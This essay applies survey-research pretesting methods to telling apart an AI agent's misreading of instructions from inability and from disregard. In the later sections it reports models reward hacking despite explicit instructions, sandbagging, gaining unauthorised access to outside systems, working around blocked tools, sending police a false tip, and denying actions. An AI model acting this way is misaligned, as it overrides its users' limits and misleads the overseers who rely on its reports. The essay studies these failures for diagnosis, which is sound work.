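# Diagnosing how language models misread instructions, with methods from survey research

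## How questions and instructions come to be misread

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to what a person types. Some models only answer requests, while others work as agents, with access to files and email, and carry them out. People write these requests in ordinary language, which leaves things open, and the model sometimes acts on a reading the person did not intend. That is a misreading, and what the person meant is the intended reading.

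Survey researchers have faced the same problem for much longer. They put one question to thousands of strangers and need them all to understand it the same way. Since the 1980s they have developed methods for checking whether respondents do.

Suppose a manager gives an agent this request: "Remove the duplicate customers from the list and send it to sales." The manager hasn't defined "duplicate". Two rows that agree in every field are surely duplicates. Two rows with the same email address and different phone numbers may be. A father and son with the same name at the same address are not, though their rows look more alike than the previous pair. Most people would keep one row per customer, but the words also fit deleting every row that has a duplicate. "It" presumably means the cleaned list, but it could also mean the file that everybody calls "the list". In that case, an agent that saved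 its work as a copy will send sales the old, uncleaned version.

### Ambiguity and underspecification

Wording is ambiguous when it supports two or more distinct readings. The source can be a single word, such as "customer", which can mean a person or the firm that pays the invoice. It can also be reference, as when "it" could refer to more than one thing. A third source is scope, meaning how much of a sentence a word or phrase applies to. If the manager had written "send a list to every salesperson", that could mean one list for the whole department or a different list for each salesperson, even though no word in the sentence has two meanings. People also use the term more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Jane's sister will come to visit" is sometimes called ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, but that theorists often find it useful to distinguish ambiguity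 from vagueness, underspecification and dependence on context. By that standard, "duplicate" is probably vague, because it has one meaning but no sharp line where similar rows become the same customer.

Underspecification is wording that leaves out something needed to do the task. For example, a request may give no rule for choosing between two rows that list different phone numbers for the same customer. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for agents, defines an ambiguous request as one with several valid interpretations, each of which leads to a complete answer, and an underspecified request as one that lacks information anyone would need to do the task. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) says that ambiguity leaves it uncertain which problem the user means to pose, while in underspecification the problem is clear but facts of the case are missing. It also argues that ambiguity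 tends to be easy to notice because the competing readings are there in the words, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace and a model can silently fill in a value. The claim about missing facts seems right, but the claim about ambiguity is too optimistic, because a reader who has settled on one meaning of "it" does not usually see the other.

The term "underspecification" sometimes includes ambiguity. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguity of words and of reference as a type of underspecification, and *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents, uses the term for both ambiguous and missing information.

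AM-Bench measures how such gaps affect agents' work by blurring or removing one kind of information at a time and comparing the outcome with runs on the full request. When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask for what they needed. When background was unclear or missing, the main effect was that agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that models process), without succeeding more often. Gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with the constraints by 73. Where a constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more often than on the full request, and every finished run failed the compliance check. An agent cannot obey a rule that nobody gave it, so this last result reflects the missing information and is little evidence of how well agents read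 instructions. Even so, the person who made the request receives a finished job with no sign that anything is wrong.

People also normally leave things out when they write. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people received complete instructions and had to convey them through a chat window. They passed on the whole instruction 34% of the time.

### Four stages of answering

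In the first of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues (1984), the psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided answering a survey question into four operations. The respondent has to understand the question (comprehension), recall the relevant facts (retrieval), weigh them if the question calls for it (judgement) and choose an answer to give (response). Each operation can fail in its own way. The middle column below follows Tourangeau's example, a question about whether the respondent had seen a doctor in the past two weeks. The right-hand column is a proposed analogy for a model working on the customer list.

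| Stage | A person asked about doctor's visits | A model given the customer request |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Takes "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before | Takes "remove the duplicates" to mean deleting every row that has a twin |
| Retrieval | Remembers two similar visits as one | Reads only the first part of a long file |
| Judgement | Cannot quite date a visit and puts it on the wrong side of the limit | Knows that a duplicate means the same person, and takes father and son for one |
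| Response | Leaves out a visit that is embarrassing to mention | Deletes the wrong rows through a slip in a formula |

Only the first row contains misreadings. A model can make the other errors even when it reads the request exactly as the manager meant it, and rewording the request is unlikely to fix them. Rewording also won't fix a model that reads the request correctly and then does something else.

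Tourangeau pointed out that the order of the stages varies and that a respondent may pick an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. Questions of meaning can also arise late. People rarely wonder whether a telephone call counts as seeing a doctor until they remember such a call, and then, Tourangeau suggested, they decide by what the situation seems to demand. Similarly, whether the firm with branches in two cities is one customer or two depends on what "customer" means, and the question arises only when the agent reaches those rows.

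Other researchers divide the process into more or fewer steps, but according to Schaeffer and Presser's *The Science of Asking Questions*, most versions include understanding the question, finding or constructing an answer, and reporting it in the required form. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the approach still produced useful research but neglected motivation and social setting. Respondents cut corners, and they treat an interview as a conversation.

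### Where the parallel is weak

A model produces its output piece by piece, with no visible point where reading the instruction ends and work on the task begins. Comprehension in people is hidden too, but a survey researcher can question a person a minute after they answer, and that person remembers something of how they reached the answer. A researcher who questions a model in a fresh session is questioning a new run that never did the task.

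Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, tackle this directly, for the case in which one model sends a message to another. They lay out a chain:

intended task → message → task the receiver infers → action

If a receiver is asked "Who designed this building?" and answers "an architect", it has inferred the wrong task. If it names the wrong architect, it has inferred the right task but failed at it. The paper defines interpretation risk as the probability that the inferred task differs from the intended one, and capability risk as the probability that the action fails given that the inference was correct. A receiver can also infer the wrong task and still give an answer that passes the check, so passing does not prove that it inferred the intended task.

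The third link in the chain, the receiver's reading of the message, cannot be observed directly. To measure it, Yang and colleagues show the receiver the message in a separate call and have it choose among the intended task, one similar task, and an option for "none of these" or "unclear". On the same messages, different models made errors at substantially different rates. Yang and colleagues are rightly cautious about what this measures, because the options may change how the model reads the message, and the task it picks from a list may not be the one it would have pursued without the list. They also do not treat the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, as a definitive record of how it read the message.

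When a model's internals are open to inspection, researchers can look there for its interpretation of a message. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The closing words were identical, and only the clause before them showed whether the sender wanted admiration or criticism. A simple classifier, trained on a small model's internal state just before it replied, told the two intentions apart perfectly, even for phrasings outside its training set. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance. Yet when the sender wanted admiration, only 65% of the model's replies fit that wish; the rest offered unrequested feedback. The intention was recoverable in all six models in the main comparison, but three of them showed this gap between the recoverable intention and the reply.

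The claim that models have "no observable comprehension step" needs qualifying, because something like an interpretation does leave traces in a model's internal states. Kwon's method is not a general test of how a model read an instruction, though. Its classifier only had to separate two intentions chosen in advance, which is much easier than finding out what a model took "duplicate" to mean. The method also requires access to internal states, which companies do not give outsiders for their strongest models. The result makes misreadings harder to diagnose from behaviour alone, because a model may represent the point of an instruction internally and still give a reply that misses it.

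### Misreadings that nobody notices

A distinction from research on human conversation applies better to models. *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) separates two ways in which a listener can go wrong. In not understanding, the listener finds no interpretation, or finds several and cannot choose, and is aware of the problem. In misunderstanding, the listener arrives at a wrong interpretation and, at least at first, believes it is complete and correct. Diagnosis doesn't require settling whether a model is aware of anything, because it relies on signs in the output. An agent that asks which row to keep gives the manager a chance to step in, which the manager doesn't get if the agent deletes both rows and reports success.

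People discover a misunderstanding, if at all, when the listener finds that the next remark makes no sense, or when the speaker gets an odd reply and works out what happened. Surveys offer few such moments. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) reproduces an interview in which a respondent was asked whether they had done any work for pay last week. School was out, but the respondent was still drawing a salary. The interviewer, trained not to explain terms, said it was up to the respondent and took the answer as a yes, although it should have been a no under the survey's definition.

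Many survey respondents don't ask what a question means, even when help is available. In laboratory telephone interviews, respondents asked for clarification in 47% of deliberately unclear cases, such as whether a floor lamp is household furniture. On a web form, where asking took one click, people who had been instructed to check the definitions asked in 83% of such cases, and people who only knew that definitions existed asked in 23%. Conrad and Schober think respondents don't ask because they have no reason to suspect that ordinary words have special meanings, and because an error has no consequences for them. They cite a supporting experiment. People who had to count bedrooms to look up a rent, and would get the wrong rent if they miscounted, asked what "bedroom" meant in 47.7% of the unclear cases. People who answered a survey question about the same floor plans asked in 23.4%. Instructions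 to a model resemble the survey more than the rent search, because the consequences of a misreading fall on whoever wrote the instructions.

Misreadings also stay hidden because most of the time they do no harm. In a study of questions about smoking that Conrad and Schober describe, respondents' understanding differed from the official definitions on at least one feature 59% of the time. In fewer than half of those cases, respondents changed their answers after reading the definitions. The rest had the wrong concept, but their circumstances meant that the difference didn't affect their answers. Similarly, an agent that treats entries with the same address as duplicates can clean many lists without causing a problem before it deletes the records of family members who live together.

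A model given a vague request may adopt a default interpretation without asking what was meant, which Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025) list among the known failures in *A Survey of LLM Alignment*. People do this too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines task dialogues in which the human participants almost never asked about an unclear reference and instead acted on their own guess at what it meant. Language models given the same material did sometimes ask.

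### How survey researchers came to test comprehension

A pretest is a trial of a question or instruction, before real use, to find out how people understand it. *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004) traces the practice to the beginnings of the modern sample survey in the mid-1930s. For decades, interviewers tried the questionnaire on a few dozen people at most, someone tallied the answers, and the interviewers described what had gone badly. One leading expert thought that 12 to 25 interviews would usually expose the main faults; another put the number at 20 to 50. Presser and colleagues find no scientific evidence for that confidence. They point out that the method catches only visible problems, such as hesitation or refusal, and misses respondents who misunderstand a question but answer it anyway.

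In the mid-1960s, William Belson's interviewers in London went back to people the day after an ordinary interview, reminded them of a question and their answer, and asked exactly what they had thought the question meant. They recorded 265 of these follow-up interviews. The method had little influence, possibly because it took so much labour. It also relied on people remembering what they had thought the day before, and later research gives reason to doubt that they can do so reliably.

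The change came with a conference on the cognitive aspects of survey methodology, for which Tourangeau wrote his account of the four stages. Elizabeth Loftus then analyzed how people answer questions about past events by having them think aloud, a technique she borrowed from Herbert Simon's studies of problem solving. In 1985 the National Center for Health Statistics, a United States government agency, opened the first "cognitive laboratory" for testing questionnaires, and other agencies soon opened their own. Their main tool was the cognitive interview, in which people answer a question and then report how they understood it. *Cognitive Interviewing*, a set of University of Michigan guidelines by Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, recommends the method for consent forms and instructions as well as questions.

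### What has reached AI so far

Much research connects surveys and AI, but little of it examines how models read. Much of it uses models as tools. In *More Parameters Than Populations*, Eck (2025) reviews applications before, during and after the collection of survey data. In *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that asks human respondents how they understood a survey item. They found large gaps between what researchers meant by some of the most common questions and what respondents took them to mean.

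A second line of work uses models in place of people to answer questionnaires. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40 million such answers and found that the structure of the questions and the method of producing answers significantly affected how closely they matched human ones. This finding is a reason to be careful about wording and format, but it doesn't show whether a model misread a question or understood it and differs from people.

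In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) make the fullest argument for bringing survey methods into AI, with a focus on training data. Models learn partly from labels that people assign, such as whether a post is offensive or which of two replies is better. Eckman and colleagues argue that labelling is much like filling in a questionnaire, and they apply the four stages to it. They note that people can return to earlier stages, so the answer options can change how a labeller understands the question. Some of their predictions already had support. In an experiment by Kern and colleagues, labellers flagged more tweets when they judged hate speech and offensive language on separate screens, and models trained on those labels performed better. Eckman and colleagues also propose using cognitive interviews to test the instructions given to labellers.

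In all this work, people read the instructions. A labeller's misreading can reach a model through the labels, which makes the proposal relevant, but the proposal offers no way to learn what an agent took "duplicate" to mean. The emphasis had changed little by May 2026, when Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) taught *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course that again focused on training data, at the conference of American public opinion researchers. The closest thing to a pretest with the model as respondent is Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice check, which they designed for messages that one model sends to another.

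## Telling a misreading from inability and from disregard

When the sales team receives a customer list with rows missing, the manager can't always tell from the list what went wrong. The agent may have misread "remove the duplicate customers" as an instruction to delete every copy of a duplicated row. It may have tried to keep one row per customer but matched the rows badly, which is a capability error. Or it may have understood the request and acted against it, for instance by dropping rows that were hard to match so that the result would look clean, which is disregard. Clearer wording helps only with a misreading, so the manager needs to know which of these happened.

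### Three tests

Three tests together narrow down the cause. Researchers have used each in some form, but combining them as described here is a proposal.

The manager first spells out the intended reading and runs the task again: "Keep one row for each customer and delete the extra ones. Rows with the same email address belong to the same customer. Send sales the cleaned file." If the agent now succeeds, it can do the task, and the original wording was probably the problem.

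Next, the manager shows the model the original wording in a fresh session and asks it to choose among several readings without carrying out the task. This is close to Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice check, and the options can influence the model's reading here too.

For the third test, the manager goes back to runs on the original wording and works out which reading the agent acted on, not whether it succeeded, because an agent can act on the intended reading and still make mistakes. The reading is usually clear from the file. If every customer who had a duplicate is missing from it, the agent acted on the delete-both reading. If nearly all of them have exactly one row left, it acted on the intended one.

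A model can respond differently each time it gets the same request, so each test takes many runs. In the table, "yes" means "in most runs" and "no" means "in few runs".

| Succeeds when spelled out | Picks out the intended reading | Acts on it as originally worded | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No misreading; the remaining failures are slips |
| Yes | No | No | Misreading |
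| Yes | Yes | No | Disregard, or a misreading that the question itself corrected |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model's usual habit happens to fit the request, or the question was unclear |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | Capability error |
| No | Yes | No | Disregard that clearer wording doesn't cure, or a task beyond the model, which did something easier |
| No | No | No | The model can't follow the request at all, or the spelled-out version is unclear too |

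A model's behaviour is hardest to interpret when it succeeds with the intended reading spelled out and can pick that reading from a list, but otherwise acts on a different one. This looks like disregard, but the model may not have thought of the intended reading until it saw the list. It may also have understood the instruction and then forgotten it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an organisation that tests AI models, mentions a programming task that allowed only a small set of operations. The models often used forbidden ones, which tended to earn a very high score. METR could not tell whether they had learned to break such rules for the score or had lost track of the rule, so it left the task out of its count. Losing track of a correctly read rule is a capability error, even though the output looks just like disregard.

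Failing the spelled-out test doesn't prove inability either. A model may hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a post about this behaviour in its Claude models, compares it to a parent who doesn't want to hand out more raisins and says there are none left. A developer can also limit a model deliberately. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which stated that safeguards on certain AI-development work would make the model less effective without the user seeing them. Until Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, a user who ran into the limit could easily have attributed the result to inability.

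### An example with invented figures

Suppose the manager runs the request 100 times as worded and 100 times spelled out. All figures in this example are invented. The agent gets 62 runs right as worded and 95 right when the reading is spelled out, a gap of 33 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.053

and 1.96 times that is about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 23 to 43. Spelling out the reading almost certainly helps, at least on this list. The interval doesn't cover other lists, with other kinds of duplicates.

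It would be natural to conclude that the agent misread the request in 33 runs out of 100, but the gap measures something slightly different. Let *m* be the share of runs in which the agent misreads the request, *c* its success rate when it reads the request correctly, and *g* its success rate when it misreads it and gets the right file anyway. Leaving disregard aside, its success rate on the original wording is

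(1 − *m*) × *c* + *m* × *g* = 0.62

If spelling out the reading removes every misreading and changes nothing else, *c* is 0.95. If a misreading never produces the right file, *g* is 0 and *m* is 35%. But if a fifth of the misread runs pass because the two readings happen to give the same file, *g* is 0.2 and *m* is 44%.

Spelling out the request can also help the agent execute it, which pushes the estimate the other way. The longer request tells the agent to match rows by email address, so an agent that already meant to keep one row per customer no longer has to invent a matching rule and possibly get it wrong. If it would succeed in only 85% of the runs it reads correctly without this help, and no misread run passes, *m* is 27%. The same two success rates thus fit a misreading rate of 27%, 35% or 44%, before any allowance for chance. Some of the 38 failures may also have come from disregard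 that the firmer wording happened to stop.

A third version of the request can partly separate the effect of practical help from that of clearer wording. The manager keeps the original sentence and adds only practical help, such as a tool that finds rows with matching email addresses, without saying what to do with those rows. If 70 of 100 runs now succeed, about 8 of the 33 points probably come from the help and 25 from the clearer wording. The manager should also open the 38 wrong files. If both rows are gone for nearly every duplicated customer, that is better evidence of misreading than any difference between success rates.

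### When the model knows the answer and gives it anyway

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave small models each item under two instructions. One was the usual request, such as to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The other was unusual but clear: pick an incorrect option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. A model that ignored the unusual instruction would give the ordinary correct answer, and a test that scored only correctness would count that as a success.

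Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. It takes the items that a model answers correctly under the usual instruction and gives the share on which the model returns the same answer under the unusual one. This excludes items that the model couldn't solve. The figures below are for five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on a reading-comprehension test written for middle-school students. Size is the number of adjustable values in the model, in billions.

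| Model size | Correct under the usual instruction | Failure rate when told to answer incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 96% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 4 | 91% | 81% |
| 9 | 93% | 25% |
| 27 | 95% | 4% |

The smallest model could answer most of the questions correctly, and it gave those answers almost every time it was told not to. Larger models did much better, though not on every test. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model solved 97% under the usual instruction, but when told to double the answer, it failed to do so about 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the next-largest model.

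These results rule out ignorance of the answers as the cause. They leave open whether the small models misread the instruction, understood it but fell back on habit, or couldn't carry it out, and Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measures show when models fail but not why. Inability is plausible because the models had no chance to reason before answering. For multiple choice, the researchers switched off the model's reasoning mode and compared the scores it gave to the four letters as its first output. The model had to find the right answer and avoid it in one step, and being able to answer the question normally doesn't show that it could do this.

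How the models read the instructions may also have mattered. Each instruction came in three wordings with the same meaning, and the results for mid-sized models depended heavily on the wording. On a set of school science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the wordings. A model that ignored every instruction to answer incorrectly would not vary so much. However, a strong habit that only the more emphatic wording overcomes would produce the same spread. Asking the models to choose between readings, as in the second of the three tests, would have helped to separate these explanations.

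### Failures that better wording would not have prevented

In 2025 METR reported questioning OpenAI's o3 about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the work. After o3 had produced a plan to do this, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten.

On another task, METR also added one of four explicit instructions to the request and ran each version 20 times. Telling the model to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most runs still included a plan to reward hack. When the request presented the task as helping scientists with real research, 14 of the 20 runs included such a plan.

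Together, these results fit the row of the table in which a model fails when the reading is spelled out, can recognise the reading, and doesn't act on it. One explanation in that row is that the task was too hard for the model, and some of METR's tasks may have been. But that doesn't rule out disregard, which requires only that the model could have refrained from violating the instruction. A model that can't reach a good score honestly can still respect the instruction by handing in a poor result or reporting that it failed.

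METR had tested its tasks on people as well as models to make sure the instructions were clear. The people had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one case of a person cheating the way the models did. METR points out that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. Even so, more people would probably have taken the models' shortcuts if the instructions had seemed to encourage them.

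Some of METR's evidence may point to misreading rather than disregard. On some tasks o3 reliably answered that its actions did fit the user's intention, and METR considers it possible that models treat some tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. When a model answers "no" afterwards, we still don't know what led it to the plan. Breunig argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, and an apology is indeed worth little as an account of why the model acted. The ten answers suggest only that the model could tell, when it saw the plan, that the user would not want it, which is all that the second test measures.

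In 2026 Anthropic misdiagnosed a series of incidents by relying on its models' own accounts. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. They had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access, and had not been told which systems were in bounds. In July, as The Decoder reported, Anthropic blamed errors in the set-up and thought that a prompt stating the limits might have been enough to prevent the incidents. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

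By then Anthropic had run something close to the spelled-out test. It restarted models partway through the recorded runs, after changing the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw added clues that the action was not authorised. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when it saw clearer signs that it was dealing with real systems and not a simulation, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding run, were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system.

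Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for cases where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. This doesn't fit neatly under either misreading or disregard. Mythos 5 seemed to have misread its situation, because it wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. But other copies drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and correcting the supposed mistake mostly left the behaviour in place. In practice, this is closer to disregard, because describing the situation more clearly was not enough to stop the behaviour.

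Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, later reported milder cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on an outside server, reached data that was restricted or required payment, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to a Korean summary on the forum PyTorchKR (2026), the company describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given.

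One of the cases that drew the most attention, by contrast, was mainly underspecification. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was forbidden to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it was not forbidden to submit forms. A false murder tip may well count as destructive, but the model had to judge that for itself, and one more sentence in the instructions would probably have prevented the tip. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. If its instructions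 told it to stop there, the wording was not at fault, and the model either lost track of the instruction or disregarded it.

A model that persists after being blocked may have taken the block for a technical fault, which would be a misreading, or recognised it as a prohibition and gone around it, which would be disregard. A reasonable start would be to describe the block to the model in a fresh session and ask it to choose whether the block is a fault or a prohibition. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks that stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have avoided some of the failures. Anthropic also notes that vague tasks come up every day in real use, so it relies on training and automatic filters as well.

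Disregard needs its own category because rewording the instruction is the wrong fix, and may hide the problem if the new wording suppresses the behaviour in tests. The category is broader than what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions. The o3 runs involved no such motivation, as far as anyone can tell. The model was pursuing the score the task offered.

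### Is a misreading an alignment failure?

Researchers disagree about whether misreadings belong under alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, takes the narrower view that an AI is aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An aligned assistant can therefore misunderstand an instruction. If it buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, it is still aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. The definition concerns motives, so better knowledge improves the assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano gave essentially the same definition in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

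*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tests OpenAI's program-writing model Codex, gives a definition of intent misalignment that is meant to be measurable. A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A model counts as capable of something if a better prompt or a modest amount of extra training could bring it out, or if the model must be able to do it in order to perform another task that it can perform. These are sufficient conditions for misalignment, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

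Chen and colleagues gave Codex programming problems preceded by three worked examples, whose solutions were either correct or contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Since Codex wrote better code after good examples, it was capable of doing so. For the other condition, Chen and colleagues assumed that light training could easily teach it to detect such an instruction. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had hurt performance largely by confusing the model, because its training data contained many similar mistakes.

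Codex is not aligned under either definition. Chen and colleagues describe it as better seen as "trying" to continue the text than to help the user, and Christiano's definition requires a system to be trying to help. The definitions lead to different conclusions about an assistant that does try to help. The table below applies both to the patterns set out earlier, giving the three test results in the same order.

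| Pattern | Christiano's definition | The Codex definition |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes: occasional slips | Aligned, if the model is trying to help | Misaligned in the runs with slips, if taken literally |
| Yes, no, no: misreading | Aligned, if it is trying | Misaligned if a better prompt or light training would let it tell which reading the user wants |
| Yes, yes, no: disregard, or a misreading corrected by the question | Misaligned if disregard, aligned if misreading | Misaligned either way |
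| Yes, no, yes: right by habit, or an unclear question | Aligned, if it is trying | Not shown to be misaligned, because the user gets the preferred output |
| No, either, yes: capability error | Aligned, if it is trying | Not shown to be misaligned, unless it has a hidden ability to succeed |
| No, yes, no: persistent disregard, or a task beyond the model | Misaligned if disregard, aligned if it is doing its best | Misaligned if it could have given a result the user would prefer, including an honest report of failure |
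| No, no, no: can't follow the request, or the request is still unclear | Aligned, if it is trying; at very low ability the question may make no sense | Not shown to be misaligned |

Whether a plain misreading counts as misalignment depends on what counts as being able to tell what the user wants. An agent that keeps one row when told to keep one, and deletes both when told to delete both, can tell those two instructions apart. Chen and colleagues accept roughly that much as evidence for Codex. If it is enough, almost every misreading by a competent model is misalignment, even when nothing in the request or its context pointed to the intended reading. A stricter test would require that the model can tell what the user wants from the original wording. That is fairer to the model, because a request that no careful reader could resolve wouldn't count against it.

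The strongest argument for Christiano's definition is that it separates failures that need different remedies. If the manager's agent gets 95 of 100 runs right and fails the rest through careless matching, it plainly can do the task and tell what the manager wants, so the Codex definition, taken literally, counts each of those five runs as misalignment. A term that covers both a typing slip and a rigged score is of little use to someone deciding what to fix. Chen and colleagues themselves note that their definition has problems.

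A good argument for the Codex definition is that nobody can observe trying. Christiano accepts that it is unclear how to apply words such as "intention" to an AI system. When a model picks the right reading but acts on another, his definition can't be applied until someone settles whether the model misread the request, which the tests have left open. The Codex definition can be applied from behaviour alone. It was also meant to find problems that don't go away as models improve, and the Codex gap widened with model size. Farajidizaji and Raina found mostly the reverse for unusual instructions, so we can't safely assume that misreadings in general will either fade or grow.

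Christiano's distinction is harder to apply but more useful for diagnosis, because it separates failures that call for rewording the instruction from those that call for retraining or restraining the model. Current usage often ignores this difference. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot. They report that the models often failed to understand their environment, which made them "much less aligned and safe". In their examples, one model brings a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and another denies entering a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. The denial is an alignment failure on either definition, but bringing the knife is one in Christiano's sense only if the model knew what it was handing over and to whom.

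Under Christiano's definition, an aligned assistant that is unsure what a request means tries to handle clarification the way the person would want. Before deciding whether to ask, it weighs how much the decision matters, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this and still be aligned. But if an agent permanently deletes customer records on a guess when the manager was available to answer a question, that is some evidence that it wasn't trying very hard to find out what the manager wanted.

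## Writing down the intended meaning and building test cases

Each of the three tests compares the agent's behaviour with what the manager meant, so somebody has to know the intended meaning in enough detail to decide about every row. People rarely do when they type a request. The manager who wrote "remove the duplicate customers" has probably never thought about a couple who share an email address. If the agent merges the couple into one row, the manager may decide afterwards that this was right or that it was a mistake, depending on whether the couple complains, and nobody can count misreadings if the standard changes with the results.

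The manager should therefore write down the intended meaning before the first run. If a run turns up a case that the written meaning doesn't settle, the manager leaves that case out of the score and adds a rule for the next round.

### A key for the customer list

Statistical agencies already write down the intended meaning of their questions. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) reproduces the official definition for the US survey question "How many people live in this house?" The definition includes lodgers, live-in servants and household members temporarily away on business or holiday. It excludes overnight guests, staff who go home at night, and people living elsewhere for work, in the armed forces or at college, even if they would give the house as their legal address.

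Inclusions and exclusions are enough for a survey question. An instruction to an agent also needs a description of the output and a rule for doubtful cases, because the agent will handle those cases somehow, even if the manager hasn't thought of them. The table shows a proposed key for the manager's request, assuming that sales wants to email every customer once about a new offer.

| Point to settle | What the manager means | Where the agent could find this |
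|---|---|---|
| Included as duplicates | Rows with the same email address, even if the name, phone number or postal address differs | Last month's cleaned list, in the same folder |
| Excluded | Rows with different email addresses, even if the name and postal address match | Last month's cleaned list |
| What "remove" means | Keep one row for each customer | Ordinary usage |
| Which row to keep | The one with the latest update | Nowhere |
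| Output | A new file with the same columns, sent to the sales department's shared address; the old file stays as it was | The request and the address book, except for keeping the old file |
| Doubtful cases | Keep any row that has no email address, and tell the manager | Nowhere |

The first two rules settle several cases. The father and son both stay on the list if they have separate email addresses, and so do a firm's branches in two cities. The couple with a shared address become one customer, which the manager can accept because one mailbox needs only one message about the offer. The same rule would work badly for a list of people who owe money, so a key written for one request doesn't carry over to another that uses the same words.

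The last column separates misreading from underspecification. An agent that keeps the oldest row hasn't misread anything, because the manager's preference for the latest one isn't written anywhere the agent can see. The manager should score lines like that separately, or put the rules where the agent can find them.

A written key can be unclear. An easy check is to give a colleague the key and ten awkward rows, then compare the colleague's answers with the manager's. Schober and colleagues had professional interviewers spend about an hour on the official definitions, with a quiz and a group discussion, before making any calls.

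### Simple and complicated cases in survey interviews

Those interviewers took part in an experiment that shows why the choice of test cases matters as much as the key. Schober and colleagues took twelve questions from large US government surveys, four each about work, housing and purchases. The agencies had pretested all of them, some extensively, and had an official definition for each main term.

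The respondents answered from fictional scenarios, such as a floor plan, a description of someone's job or a shopping receipt, rather than from their own lives. The official definition fixed the right answer in advance. Each question had two scenarios, one in which the facts fitted the question straightforwardly and one, called a complicated mapping, in which it was unclear whether the facts fell under the question's words, so that different readings gave different answers.

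One question asked whether a woman called Pat had more than one job last week. In the straightforward scenario, she babysat for one family all week, and in the complicated one, she babysat for different families on different days. The official definition counts the complicated case as one job, because she did the same kind of work for each employer in an occupation where having several employers is common. Many people would call it several jobs.

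Fifty-five interviewers from the Census Bureau telephoned 109 paid respondents, each of whom got six straightforward and six complicated scenarios. The interviewers couldn't see the scenarios. All of them read out the questions as written, but Schober and colleagues had trained them in five different ways of handling confusion:

- One group never explained anything and left the meaning to the respondent.
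- Two groups explained a term only when the respondent explicitly asked, one by reading from the official definition and the other in their own words.
- Two groups also explained whenever they thought the respondent needed it, again either from the script or in their own words.

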